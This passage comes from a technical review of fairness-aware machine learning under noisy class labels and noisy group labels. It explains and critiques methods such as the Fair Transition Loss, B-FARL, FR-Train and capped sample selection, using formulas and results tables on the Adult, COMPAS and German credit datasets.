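and subtracting gives $\tilde r_1-\tilde r_0=(1-\alpha-\beta)(r_1-r_0)$. Mixing the groups shrinks the gap but never reverses it. To keep the true gap within a tolerance $\tau$, the trainer enforces the smaller tolerance $\tau(1-\alpha-\beta)$ on the recorded groups. With $\alpha=\beta=0.15$, a target of 5 points becomes 3.5. The same rule works for equal opportunity, with the shares measured among clean positives.

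A trainer who wants exact parity doesn't need to know the noise rates, because the tolerance is zero whatever they are. This doesn't hold for equalized odds when the class labels contain errors, since a model with exact parity on the observed labels can still have a large gap on the true ones. A moderately wrong estimate does limited harm. If the true multiplier is 0.7 and the trainer uses 0.8, a target of 5 points produces a gap of at most 5.7.

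Lamy and colleagues flipped 15% of the recorded races in COMPAS, in both directions, and enforced demographic parity. The rescaled tolerance kept the true violation close to the target and lost a little accuracy. Training that ignored the noise exceeded the target by a wide margin, while a method that first tried to correct each person's recorded group lost much more accuracy. On 3,738 law school records, with 20% of one group's membership flipped, results stayed close to those from clean data as long as the estimated flip rate was reasonably accurate. Each figure averages only three runs.

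Flipping group records on purpose also protects privacy. An organisation could flip 15% of the group records, publish the data along with that rate, and let others train fair models without learning any individual's group for certain.

The rescaling handles two groups and differences between rates. Celis, Huang and colleagues extend the idea to any number of groups and to ratios between rates in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2021). Ratios matter when positive predictions are rare, since rates of 0.5% and 2% differ by only 1.5 points but one is four times the other. They multiply the recorded group counts by the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities, the same operation that recovers clean TPRs from observed labels. They suggest estimating the matrix from a small verified sample, or from census data that link surnames and addresses to race. In most of their tests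 on Adult and COMPAS, the method gave fairer results than unconstrained training with little loss of accuracy.

Both approaches need the recorded group to carry some information about the true group. Ghazimatin et al. (2022) describe a ranking of four job applicants in which both men rank above both women. When a model that guesses gender gets one man and one woman wrong, the ranking looks perfectly balanced. Half of each recorded group is misplaced, so $1-\alpha-\beta=0$ and no rescaling can recover the true gap.

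*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) plans for the worst case instead. For each pair of groups, it computes an AUC, the chance that a positive from one group scores higher than a negative from the other. The fairness violation is the largest gap between any of these AUCs and the overall AUC. The method assumes that at most a share $\gamma$ of the positive-negative pairs have a wrong group recorded. It considers every reweighting of the pairs that moves at most a share $\gamma$ of the total weight, and trains the model to satisfy the fairness constraint under the least fair one. A model that satisfies the constraint only on the recorded groups may exceed its limit by up to $\gamma$ on the true groups.

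The experiments on tabular data flipped between 10% and 50% of the recorded group labels. The comparison method, MinimaxFairAUC, assumes these labels are correct. Each cell gives the overall AUC, then the fairness violation.

| Dataset, share flipped | No fairness rule | MinimaxFairAUC | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 10% | 0.916 / 0.079 | 0.906 / 0.035 | 0.906 / 0.033 |
| Adult, 50% | 0.913 / 0.077 | 0.901 / 0.038 | 0.898 / 0.032 |
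| Bank marketing, 10% | 0.929 / 0.157 | 0.915 / 0.125 | 0.904 / 0.088 |
| Bank marketing, 50% | 0.929 / 0.157 | 0.915 / 0.123 | 0.904 / 0.088 |
| Credit card default, 10% | 0.776 / 0.070 | 0.754 / 0.030 | 0.765 / 0.019 |
| Credit card default, 50% | 0.777 / 0.072 | 0.753 / 0.027 | 0.745 / 0.024 |

The worst-case method has the lowest violation in every row, usually with a slightly lower AUC. With two groups, flipping half the records makes the recorded group random, so a method that relies on it should do no better than one with no fairness rule. MinimaxFairAUC nevertheless does about as well at 50% noise as at 10%. Much of the improvement in this table must therefore come from something other than the group records, perhaps the training objective, so the table is weak evidence about robustness to group noise in particular. The worst-case method's result at 50% is less surprising, because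 that method guards against unfairness to any sufficiently large set of pairs, whatever their recorded groups.

The image experiments are closer to a real case. In datasets for detecting deepfakes, each face has a gender label, and nobody can check that label for generated faces. The researchers estimated $\gamma$ at 0.02 using CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They tested whether each picture matched "a photo of a" followed by its recorded group better than "a photo without" that group. They then trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on four. On Celeb-DF, which was not used in training, the worst-case method reduced the violation to 0.073, from 0.141 for the best competing method, while the AUC fell from 0.721 to 0.711. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the 2% estimate, and CLIP may misjudge some groups' faces more often than others.

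## Building group-specific noise into the loss: the Fair Transition Loss and B-FARL

Most of the corrections described so far need a separate fairness constraint alongside the corrected loss. Two methods drop the constraint and build each group's noise rates into the loss itself, in the hope that a model trained on corrected labels will also treat the groups fairly. The Fair Transition Loss (de Mello Canalli et al., 2024) does this with transition matrices, and B-FARL (Bias-Tolerant Fair Regularized Loss, 2021) does it with a version of peer loss.

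### One transition matrix per group

The Fair Transition Loss is forward correction, which converts the network's prediction into a chance of a positive record before comparing it with the observed label, with a different matrix for each group. In place of the clean label it assumes an unobserved "fair class", the label a person would have had without discrimination. With positives first, the matrix for group $z$ is

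$$T_z=\begin{pmatrix}1-p_z&p_z\\d_z&1-d_z\end{pmatrix}$$

De Mello Canalli calls $p_z$ the promotion rate and $d_z$ the demotion rate, after their effect on predictions. The promotion rate is the probability that an example whose fair label is positive is recorded as negative, so it corresponds to $\epsilon_z^+$. A high promotion rate makes the network rely less on negative records and predict more positives. The demotion rate corresponds to $\epsilon_z^-$.

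An example from the Adult data, where the positive class is a high income, shows the effect on individual people. The tuning described below selected one set of rates with $p=0.165$ and $d=0.037$ for men, and $p=0.432$ and $d=0.005$ for women. Suppose the network gives a man and a woman the same 70% chance of being in the positive class. The chance of being recorded as positive is then $0.7\times0.568+0.3\times0.005=0.40$ for the woman and $0.7\times0.835+0.3\times0.037=0.60$ for the man. The loss is minus the logarithm of the chance of the person's recorded label. The "push" in the table is the size of the gradient on the network's score.

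| | Ordinary loss | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a positive record | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Loss if the record is negative | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Downward push on the score | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Loss if the record is positive | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Upward push on the score | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Positive records influence training about as much as they would under the ordinary loss. Negative records influence it less, and a woman's negative record has less than a third of its usual influence.

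### What the theorem guarantees

De Mello Canalli proves that the minimiser of the corrected loss on the unfair labels is also the minimiser of the ordinary loss on the fair ones. The proof follows the one for forward correction and treats the network's output function and the matrix together as a single new output function, which can be inverted if the matrix can. With two classes the argument is short. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted chance of a positive record equals the true chance $\tilde p_z(x)$, so the network's own output settles at

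$$f(x)=\frac{\tilde p_z(x)-d_z}{1-p_z-d_z}$$

If the rates are right, the network's output is the chance that the person's fair class is positive. Suppose 30% of both the men and the women with certain features have positive records. With the rates above, the network's output is 0.52 for these women and 0.33 for these men, so it classifies only the women as positive. To do this, it must be able to tell the groups apart, from the recorded sex or from features that reveal it.

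The theorem assumes that both matrices are correct and invertible, and that the network is flexible enough and the data plentiful enough to reach the minimum. A matrix is not invertible when its two rates sum to 1. The predicted chance of a positive record is then $d_z$ whatever the network outputs, so the network learns nothing from that group's records. If the rates sum to more than 1, the denominator is negative and the network learns the labels backwards, giving high scores to people with negative records.

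The method does not estimate the noise rates, so nothing in it prevents the search from trying rates that reverse a group's labels. De Mello Canalli treats the rates as four hyperparameters and searches each one from 0 to 1. A random draw of the four has a three in four chance of reversing the labels of at least one group, so the search has to discard those settings based on their poor performance.

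### Choosing the four rates

The search looks for the rates that maximize performance minus fairness violation, weighted equally. Performance is either accuracy or the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for chance and −1 for perfectly reversed predictions. Unlike accuracy, MCC does not reward always guessing the larger class. Pairing each of the two performance measures with each of three fairness criteria (demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds) gives six objectives.

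1. Shuffle the dataset and set aside 20% for testing. Split the rest 80/20 into training and validation data.
2. Run 100 trials. A Tree-structured Parzen Estimator proposes each new setting by modelling which earlier settings scored well, and Hyperband, a pruning method, stops unpromising trials early.
3. Retrain with the best setting and score the result on the test data.
4. Repeat everything 15 times with new shuffles.

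The network has two hidden layers of 100 units. Each method got 100 tuning trials, although the Fair Transition Loss had five hyperparameters to tune (the four rates and dropout) and the competing methods had only one or two.

### Do the matrices describe bias?

In the thesis, De Mello Canalli considers whether the four extra hyperparameters describe bias in the data or simply make the model more flexible, and argues that the rates selected for Adult make sense. Under MCC and demographic parity, the women's promotion rate is 0.878, which fits the 19-point gap in positive predictions that an ordinary classifier shows. Accuracy objectives lead to higher demotion rates for men, as expected when three-quarters of the records are negative.

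The network flags a person when $\tilde p_z(x)$ exceeds $(1-p_z+d_z)/2$, the same threshold as in Novello and Tonello's correction. With enough data, each matrix therefore has the same effect as applying a group-specific threshold to an ordinary estimate of the chance of a positive record. The last two columns give these thresholds for the rates in the thesis.

| Objective | Men $p$ / $d$ | Women $p$ / $d$ | Men's threshold | Women's threshold |
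|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, demographic parity | 0.076 / 0.056 | 0.878 / 0.043 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| MCC, equal opportunity | 0.455 / 0.292 | 0.575 / 0.329 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| MCC, equalized odds | 0.165 / 0.037 | 0.432 / 0.005 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy, demographic parity | 0.110 / 0.470 | 0.446 / 0.023 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy, equal opportunity | 0.326 / 0.389 | 0.530 / 0.311 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy, equalized odds | 0.286 / 0.497 | 0.094 / 0.228 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

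Women have the lower threshold every time, and the difference is largest under demographic parity, so the search responds sensibly to the data and the objective. But the rates can't describe how the labels went wrong, because that history is fixed in the Adult records, while the women's promotion rate ranges from 0.09 to 0.88 depending on the measure being optimised.

The rates are also inconsistent with the records. If a group's two rates sum to less than 1, its share of positive records must be at least $d$. In Adult, that share is about 31% for men and 11% for women, which rules out four of the six rows. The rates in the other two rows put too low a limit on the chance that a woman has a high-income record, whatever her features. That limit is 12% for a promotion rate of 0.878 and 57% for a rate of 0.432, but the figures from Wang and colleagues' Adult case study imply that about two-thirds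 of the women their unconstrained classifier predicted to be high earners had such a record.

So the objection is largely right, and the useful comparison, which the thesis doesn't include, would be with an ordinary network that has one tuned threshold per group. Another experiment in the thesis also fits the threshold reading. Raising only the protected group's promotion rate lowered that group's false negative rate on all four datasets, raised its false positive rate, and left most other error rates steady up to a promotion rate of about 0.95. Lowering the group's threshold would have the same effects. De Mello Canalli takes these results as evidence that the method doesn't harm the group it is meant to help.

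### Results against other fair training methods

De Mello Canalli compared the Fair Transition Loss with five methods on four datasets and six objectives, making 120 comparisons. The five methods were an ordinary network; Prejudice Remover, a logistic regression with a penalty for dependence on the sensitive attribute; Adversarial Debiasing; Gerry Fair Classifier, set here to equalise false negative rates; and Adaptive Priority Reweighting, which gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary. Each comparison used the Almost Stochastic Order test, which checks whether one method's 15 scores are generally higher than another's and returns a value between 0 and 1. A value below 0.5 counted as a win.

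The Fair Transition Loss won 69 of the 120, and in 48 of them the value was below 0.2.

| Dataset (sensitive attribute) | Wins with MCC, of 15 | Wins with accuracy, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 12 | 9 |
| Bank marketing (age under 25) | 13 | 3 |
| COMPAS (race) | 11 | 11 |
| German credit (sex) | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 44 | 25 |

On Adult, the Fair Transition Loss cut the demographic parity violation from the ordinary network's 0.185 to 0.020, while MCC fell from 0.581 to 0.512. Prejudice Remover did about as well, with an MCC of 0.500 and a violation of 0.009. On the bank data, the Fair Transition Loss raised MCC from the ordinary network's 0.522 to 0.579 and cut the violation from 0.102 to 0.040. Only 13% of those records are positive, and a lower threshold tends to raise MCC on such unbalanced data, so the gain in MCC may have little to do with correcting bias.

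The method did worst on German credit and on accuracy objectives. De Mello Canalli suggests that several methods reach the Pareto front on these easier problems, which leaves no room for improvement. That may explain the ties but not the defeats. On German credit with accuracy and equalized odds, the Fair Transition Loss scored 0.622 and the ordinary network 0.681, which contradicts the thesis's conclusion that the method is at least as good as the alternatives everywhere. With five hyperparameters and only 160 validation records, the search may well have picked rates that suited the validation set by luck. Adaptive Priority Reweighting was the strongest competitor, and the Fair Transition Loss beat it in only 8 of 24 comparisons.

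Twelve of the Fair Transition Loss's wins on COMPAS need a caveat, because the ordinary network and Prejudice Remover had an MCC of about −0.3 there, and reversing all their predictions would have produced a decent classifier. De Mello Canalli suspects that the models were too small for 401 features, but a weak model scores near zero. Reversed label coding is a more likely cause, especially since the same network scored about +0.28 in a later chapter. The search range of the Fair Transition Loss lets it correct for reversed labels, which an ordinary network can't do. The Fair Transition Loss still had a higher average score than the later, working version of the network on all six objectives, so its advantage over the ordinary network looks real.

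The thesis also combines the Fair Transition Loss with a Redlining Penalty, which shrinks the network's weights on each feature in proportion to how well the feature reveals the sensitive attribute. Adding the penalty helped in 9 of 24 comparisons, five of them on Adult and three on COMPAS. It didn't help on the bank data, where the other features reveal the least about the sensitive attribute.

All of these scores use the observed labels. De Mello Canalli added no label noise, and the test labels came from the same records as the training labels. The results therefore show how well the method balances agreement with the records against parity. They don't test the theorem's guarantee, because even if a model recovered the fair classes perfectly, its predictions would count as errors wherever the records were unfair.

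### B-FARL

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification*, start from Wang and colleagues' group-weighted peer loss, which subtracts from each person's loss the loss on a randomly mismatched pair of features and label. B-FARL replaces the random pair with an average. For each person, it subtracts the loss that the prediction would have on a label drawn at random from that person's group:

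$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[w_{z_i}\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)-\beta_{z_i}\big(\tilde\pi_{z_i}\,\ell_+(x_i)+(1-\tilde\pi_{z_i})\,\ell_-(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde\pi_z$ is the group's share of positive records, $\ell_+(x)$ and $\ell_-(x)$ are the losses for a positive and a negative label, and $w_z$ and $\beta_z$ are two weights per group. The formula contains no fairness measure.

The reason for the subtraction shows up when $w_z=1/\Delta_z$, with $\Delta_z=1-\epsilon_z^+-\epsilon_z^-$ as before. Averaged over the label errors, the first term is then

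$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{\epsilon_z^-\,\ell_+(x)+\epsilon_z^+\,\ell_-(x)}{\Delta_z}$$

This is the clean loss plus a surplus that doesn't depend on the person's clean label. With noise rates of 0.20 and 0.10 and losses of 0.3 and 1.2, the surplus is $(0.03+0.24)/0.7=0.39$ for both clean positives and clean negatives. The second term of B-FARL is meant to cancel this surplus.

The cancellation is exact only if $\epsilon_z^-$ and $\epsilon_z^+$ are in the same ratio as the group's positive and negative records, that is, when the errors leave the group's share of positives unchanged. Discrimination usually changes that share. Among the women in the Edinburgh records, some heart attacks were missed but none were falsely diagnosed, so the surplus contains only $\ell_-$, and no value of $\beta$ removes it.

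B-FARL can still make the right decisions in such cases. With cross-entropy, a flexible network trained on it flags a person when the chance of a positive record exceeds

$$\tilde\pi_z+\left(\tfrac12-\tilde\pi_z\right)\left(1-\frac{\beta_z}{w_z}\right)$$

Raising $\beta_z$ from 0 to $w_z$ moves the threshold from one half to the group's share of positive records, which is 0.11 for the Edinburgh women. The right threshold for them, 0.25, corresponds to $\beta_z=0.64\,w_z$. Like the Fair Transition Loss, B-FARL in effect sets one threshold per group, but its range is narrower. If a group has mostly negative records, B-FARL can raise its threshold above one half only with a negative $\beta_z$, yet an advantaged group with many undeserved positives needs a threshold above one half.

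### The three-part decomposition

Zhang and colleagues split the expected B-FARL loss into three terms. The first is the loss on clean labels. The second is a fairness term, a weight $\lambda$ times the gap between the two groups' average losses on observed labels. The third is the remaining effect of the label errors. They argue that the classifier with the lowest clean loss minimises all three terms, and that training on B-FARL is therefore equivalent to training on clean labels.

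That argument fails whenever the noise rates differ. If group A's labels are all correct and 30% of group B's are wrong, a perfect classifier matches every recorded label in A but only 70% in B. Its average observed loss therefore differs greatly between the groups, and the fairness term penalizes it. The fairness term is also partly an arbitrary choice about how to write the loss. The derivation in the preprint's appendix splits two numbers, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, into three, $\lambda$ and one weight per group for the label-error term. $\lambda$ can take any value, including zero, if the other two change to match. B-FARL may well produce fairer models, but through the corrected thresholds rather than through a penalty on unfairness.

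The set-up also makes the strong assumption that the clean label depends only on the features and that the features are independent of the group. Together these imply that both groups have the same clean base rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real features always carry some information about the group. In de Mello Canalli's four datasets, the strongest correlation between a feature and the sensitive attribute ranges from 0.36 to 0.83.

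B-FARL also aims to handle selection bias, where a dataset contains too few positives from the protected group. Zhang and colleagues account for the missing people by raising the noise rate. If 40% of the group are positives but the sample shows 36%, about one positive in six is missing, and the method counts these people as positives recorded as negative. But they are absent from the data, so the classifier doesn't learn from wrong labels for them, as it would if they had been mislabeled.

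### Learning the weights during training

Zhang and colleagues learn $w_z$ and $\beta_z$ by meta-learning instead of cross-validation. Each round takes a trial step on the network's weights with the current $w_z$ and $\beta_z$, adjusts $w_z$ and $\beta_z$ to lower the loss at the trial weights, and then trains the network with the new values. This took 0.83 minutes, compared with 20.51 minutes for group-weighted peer loss, including its tuning.

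The second step of such a scheme usually measures the loss on a clean validation set, but here it uses B-FARL itself, and the description mentions no clean data. This is a weakness because lowering $w_z$ or raising $\beta_z$ reduces B-FARL directly, whether or not the predictions improve. The final weights must then depend heavily on the step size and the number of rounds. In an experiment on COMPAS, increasing the overall size of the $\beta$ weights up to about 0.95 improved both accuracy, measured by the F1 score, and the balance of positive predictions between groups. Beyond that, the balance kept improving while the F1 score fell.

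### Results for B-FARL

Zhang and colleagues treated the original labels of Adult, German credit and COMPAS as clean, which gave them a reference that de Mello Canalli lacked. They corrupted only the training data and tested on the original labels over ten random splits. They compared B-FARL with two methods that use fairness constraints, group-weighted peer loss, and CORES², a noisy-label method that ignores fairness.

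As the average noise rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5, B-FARL generally kept the highest F1 score. On German credit it also had the smallest equal opportunity gap and the most balanced positive rates, while on Adult it was close to group-weighted peer loss. The methods with fairness constraints often had smaller fairness violations but lower F1 scores, and both measures got worse as the noise increased. These results are encouraging at moderate noise but hard to interpret when the four noise rates average 0.5, because $\Delta_z$ then averages zero over the two groups, so at least one group's labels are useless or reversed.

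Zhang and colleagues also ran every method on simulated data without label errors. B-FARL nearly matched ordinary training, with an F1 score of 98.51% against 98.52% and an equal opportunity gap of 0.71% against 0.62%. Wang and colleagues' corrections did much worse in a similar test on the original Adult labels. But the simulated labels are fully determined by the features, so no correction could treat ordinary unpredictability as label errors, as confident learning may have done on Adult.

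### What each method needs in advance

| | Fair Transition Loss | B-FARL |
|---|---|---|
| Group of each training example | needed | needed |
| Noise rates | four, found by search | none; two weights per group, learned in training |
| Fairness measure | the user must choose one | none |
| Labels for tuning | observed labels on held-out data | none beyond the training labels |
| Assumption about the groups | each has its own matrix | features independent of group, so equal base rates |
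| Training cost | 100 trials per objective | one training run with an extra loop |

Neither method learns from the records how often the labels are wrong. In the Fair Transition Loss, the estimated rates depend on the chosen fairness measure, so under demographic parity the search would give the disadvantaged group a high promotion rate even if every record were accurate. B-FARL doesn't require the user to choose a fairness measure, but its theory treats any difference between the groups' true base rates as discrimination, and its learned weights are not checked against outside evidence.

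## Adding a robustness term, selecting examples and relabelling data

The methods so far all model label errors with noise rates, whether known, estimated or tuned. Other methods look for individual labels that seem wrong. Some compare the model's predictions with a small trusted dataset, and others drop suspicious examples or change their labels. Like confident learning, these methods can flag a correct label as wrong when the model has learned little about that person's group.

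### FR-Train: two wrong labels among ten borrowers

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) begins with an example of ten loan applicants, five men and five women. A bank lends to everyone above a threshold on one feature. Four of the men and two of the women would repay. The paper measures fairness by disparate impact, the lower group's positive prediction rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 is perfect parity. It then flips the labels of two men from positive to negative and refits the thresholds, always measuring accuracy on the clean labels.

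| | Accuracy, clean training labels | Accuracy, two labels flipped | Disparate impact, clean | Disparate impact, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Parity enforced | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fair classifier already makes two mistakes on clean labels because it must satisfy parity, and the two flipped labels cause two more. Its disparate impact stays at 1, so someone who monitored only parity would not notice the additional mistakes.

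### The three terms

FR-Train trains a classifier together with two other networks, called discriminators. The fairness discriminator predicts a person's group from the classifier's prediction. The robustness discriminator receives a record and predicts whether it came from the training data or from a clean validation set. The classifier minimises

$$L_1+\lambda_1 L_2+\lambda_2 L_3$$

while the discriminators learn to predict as well as they can.

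$L_1$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the observed labels. $L_2$ is the mutual information between the group and the prediction, meaning how much the prediction helps in guessing the group. Roh and colleagues prove that it equals the best score a discriminator can achieve:

$$I(Z;\hat Y)=\max_{D}\ \sum_z P(z)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_z(\hat Y)\mid z\big]+H(Z)$$

Here $D_z(\hat y)$ is the discriminator's probability that a person with prediction $\hat y$ belongs to group $z$, and $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the group before seeing the prediction. The screening model from the first section flagged 38 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The best discriminator gives a flagged person a 61% chance of being a man and an unflagged person a 45% chance, which makes $L_2$ about 0.012. If the model flagged both sexes equally often, both chances would be 50% and $L_2$ would be zero, so driving $L_2$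 to zero enforces demographic parity.

For equalized odds, the discriminator also receives the person's observed label and predicts group membership among people with the same observed label, so the distortion described in the second section applies.

$L_3$ measures how well the robustness discriminator can tell a training person's features, group and predicted label from a validation person's features, group and clean label. If the classifier has learned the label errors, its predictions for some people will differ from the clean labels of similar people, and the discriminator can use this difference to separate the two kinds of record. Lowering $L_3$ pushes the predictions towards the clean labels.

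$L_2$ and $L_3$ conflict when the groups' clean base rates differ. $L_3$ reaches zero only if the predictions reproduce the gap in base rates, and $L_2$ penalises that gap. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control the trade-off, and a later section covers how to choose them.

The robustness discriminator also supplies a weight for each training example, which applies to both $L_1$ and $L_2$:

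$$W=R+(1-R)\,D^r,\qquad R=\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_c}{L_d}-C\right)$$

$D^r$ is the discriminator's probability that the record is clean, $L_c$ and $L_d$ are the losses of the classifier and the discriminator, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $C$ is a constant between 0 and 3. When $R$ is near 1, all records have the same weight, and when $R$ is near 0, the weight is $D^r$. Roh and colleagues want to rely on $D^r$ only once the discriminator performs at least as well as the classifier. The printed formula seems to have the opposite effect, since a lower discriminator loss raises $R$ and evens out the weights. The ratio may be inverted. Without the weights, accuracy on corrupted COMPAS data fell from 0.670 to 0.624, while disparate impact hardly changed.

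### Results for FR-Train

Roh and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training data, all in one group, choosing the flips that would reduce accuracy most. These errors are harsher than the random ones in earlier sections. The next section covers the limits that such an adversary places on any method. The clean set was 10% as large as the training data for the synthetic dataset and 5% as large for COMPAS and Adult, where sex was the sensitive attribute.

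They compared FR-Train with three fair training methods: Fairness Constraints, Adversarial Debiasing and the reweighting method of Jiang and Nachum. They also tried cleaning the data first and then enforcing fairness. The cleaning method, by Ren and colleagues (2018), reweights the training examples to lower the loss on the same clean set. Each table cell gives the disparate impact and then the accuracy after training on corrupted labels.

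| Method | Synthetic | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.446 / 0.819 | 0.454 / 0.631 | 0.189 / 0.819 |
| Cleaning only | 0.395 / 0.869 | 0.575 / 0.646 | 0.268 / 0.840 |
| Fairness Constraints | 0.831 / 0.760 | 0.794 / 0.612 | 0.741 / 0.801 |
| Cleaning, then Fairness Constraints | 0.802 / 0.529 | 0.560 / 0.645 | 0.821 / 0.780 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 0.834 / 0.769 | 0.813 / 0.570 | 0.755 / 0.563 |
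| Cleaning, then Adversarial Debiasing | 0.808 / 0.756 | 0.820 / 0.573 | 0.834 / 0.647 |
| Jiang and Nachum | 0.827 / 0.715 | 0.838 / 0.671 | 0.760 / 0.792 |
| Cleaning, then Jiang and Nachum | 0.810 / 0.752 | 0.869 / 0.646 | 0.762 / 0.788 |
| FR-Train | 0.827 / 0.814 | 0.846 / 0.670 | 0.847 / 0.809 |

Cleaning the data first raised the fair methods' accuracy in four of the nine comparisons and lowered it in five. FR-Train was the most accurate fair method on the synthetic and Adult data, with results close to its results on uncorrupted labels. When Roh and colleagues raised the corruption of the synthetic data to 40%, FR-Train's accuracy held at 0.806 but its disparate impact fell to 0.765.

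FR-Train's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Over ten repetitions, its average accuracy was 0.805, 0.653 and 0.796 on the three datasets, one to two points below the figures in the table. On COMPAS, its average accuracy and average disparate impact (0.827) were both worse than those of Jiang and Nachum's method, which uses no clean data. When Roh and colleagues trained the fair methods on the clean set alone, Fairness Constraints reached an accuracy of 0.647 and a disparate impact of 0.796 on COMPAS, nearly as good as FR-Train's averages. On Adult, Jiang and Nachum's method trained this way reached an accuracy of 0.799, slightly above FR-Train's average, but its disparate impact was worse, at 0.795 against 0.871 for FR-Train.

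On Adult, FR-Train reaches near-parity by predicting a high income for 16.8% of the women and 14.2% of the men, although 11% of the women and 32% of the men in the test data have one. It identifies 71% of the high-earning women but only 37% of the high-earning men.

### Where the clean set comes from

Roh and colleagues crowdsourced the clean set for COMPAS and Adult. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a person's attributes and rated, on a scale of 1 to 4, how likely the person was to have a high income or to re-offend within two years. Each answer cost 3 cents. The researchers removed unreliable workers, averaged up to 11 answers about each person and treated an average above 2.5 as a positive label.

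The workers could only guess the labels, and with 11 answers per example they were about as accurate as a logistic regression trained on the true labels, which was right 65.9% of the time on COMPAS. The "clean" COMPAS labels were therefore wrong for roughly a third of people, while the attack had corrupted 10% of the training data. FR-Train still worked about as well with the workers' labels as with the true ones. On COMPAS, accuracy was 0.670 with the workers' labels and 0.674 with the true labels, and disparate impact was a little lower, at 0.846 against 0.899. On Adult, accuracy was 0.809 with both. Averaged guesses depend on the features in a regular way, which may be enough for the robustness discriminator. But guesses about who will re-offend can also contain stereotypes, which FR-Train would treat as trusted data.

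A user with no clean set can set $\lambda_2$ to zero, which turns FR-Train into an ordinary fair training method. With this setting, its accuracy on corrupted COMPAS data was 0.580. A clean set that is too small can harm training. With a 0.1% clean set, which is two people in the synthetic data, training went wrong until Roh and colleagues reduced $\lambda_2$ from 0.4 to 0.1.

Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, tested FR-Train with a validation set as noisy as the training data. On COMPAS with 10% of labels flipped, its accuracy fell from 0.620 to 0.502, about the same as random guessing. Automatically cleaning the validation set raised accuracy only to 0.531.

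### Why dropping high-loss examples can harm a group

A model usually fits correct labels before wrong ones, so a high loss is a sign of a label error. Iterative trimmed loss minimisation (ITLM), which Shen and Sanghavi introduced in 2019, alternates between training the model and keeping the examples with the lowest loss. If a share $\tau$ of the $n$ labels is correct, it solves

$$\min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor\tau n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)$$

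A record can also have a high loss because the training data contains few similar people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are mislabelled, and one small subgroup has 80 records, 8 of them mislabelled. If the model fits this subgroup badly, removing the 100 records with the highest losses might remove 30 from the subgroup, 22 of them correctly labelled. Only 70 of the removed records then come from other subgroups, which have 92 mislabelled records, so at least 22 of those stay in the training data.

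The 2021 paper found this pattern in COMPAS after dividing the records into four sets by sex and by whether re-offending was recorded. The smallest set, the recorded re-offenders of one sex, had the highest average loss at every epoch (one pass through the training data). Trimming would therefore remove a larger share of this set than of any other. The paper also compared ITLM, given the true value of $\tau$, with plain logistic regression on data with labels flipped at a range of rates. ITLM was more accurate but had larger gaps in both equalized odds and demographic parity.

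The size of the harm varies. With 10% of the COMPAS labels flipped, ITLM raised accuracy from 0.503 to 0.536 and the equalized odds disparity from 0.123 to 0.145, while the demographic parity disparity stayed at about 0.09. On the synthetic data, trimming reduced the equalized odds disparity from 0.557 to 0.424. (These disparities compare each group with the whole population. With two groups of equal size, they are half the violation as earlier sections define it.)

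### Trimming under caps

Roh and colleagues keep the trimming but limit the share of each class that can come from any one group. The cap $\lambda_{y,z}$ is the largest share of the selected examples with label $y$ that may come from group $z$, and the caps for each label sum to 1. As printed, the problem minimises the total loss over at most $\tau n$ selected examples. The best solution is then to select no examples, because the constraints set only upper limits.

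The version they solve avoids this by giving each example a profit, the largest loss in the data minus the example's own loss, and maximising the total profit of the selected examples. This is a multidimensional knapsack problem, in which every item takes up room in several knapsacks. One knapsack limits the number of selected examples to $\tau n$, and there is another of the same capacity for each combination of label and group. In the knapsack for women with positive labels, each such woman takes up $2-\lambda$, a man with a positive label $1-\lambda$, and anyone with a negative label 1.

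Suppose the capacity is 90 and the cap is 0.5. Selecting 30 positive women, 30 positive men and 30 negatives fills this knapsack exactly, since $45+15+30=90$. Selecting 40 positive women, 20 positive men and 30 negatives is not allowed, since $60+10+30=100$ exceeds the capacity. If fewer than 90 people are selected, the limit is looser, and women could make up more than half of the positives.

The problem is strongly NP-hard, and exact algorithms take exponential time. Roh and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, and training proceeds as follows in each epoch:

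1. Compute every example's loss and sort the examples from lowest to highest.
2. Go down the list, selecting each example unless it would break one of the limits.
3. Train on the selection. If a group falls short of its cap, give its examples more weight, so that it counts as much as if it had reached the cap.
4. Compare the groups' average losses within each class. Raise the cap by a small step $\alpha$ for the group with the higher loss and lower it by $\alpha$ for the other.

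The last step comes from FairBatch, an earlier method by the same researchers that adjusts how often each group is sampled during training. The tested step sizes were between 0.0001 and 0.001, so a cap can move by at most 0.1 in 100 epochs. The first 100 epochs use neither trimming nor caps, which gives the losses time to become informative. The paper gives no proof of convergence, though both methods it builds on have one under certain assumptions.

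Step 4 compares losses on observed labels. If some wrong labels remain in one group after trimming, that group's loss is higher and its cap rises, which can let in more of its wrong labels. The experiments don't isolate this effect.

### Results for capped selection

The table gives accuracy, then the equalized odds disparity, with 10% of training labels flipped to reduce accuracy as much as possible. Capped selection was given the true clean fraction, and FR-Train had its clean set.

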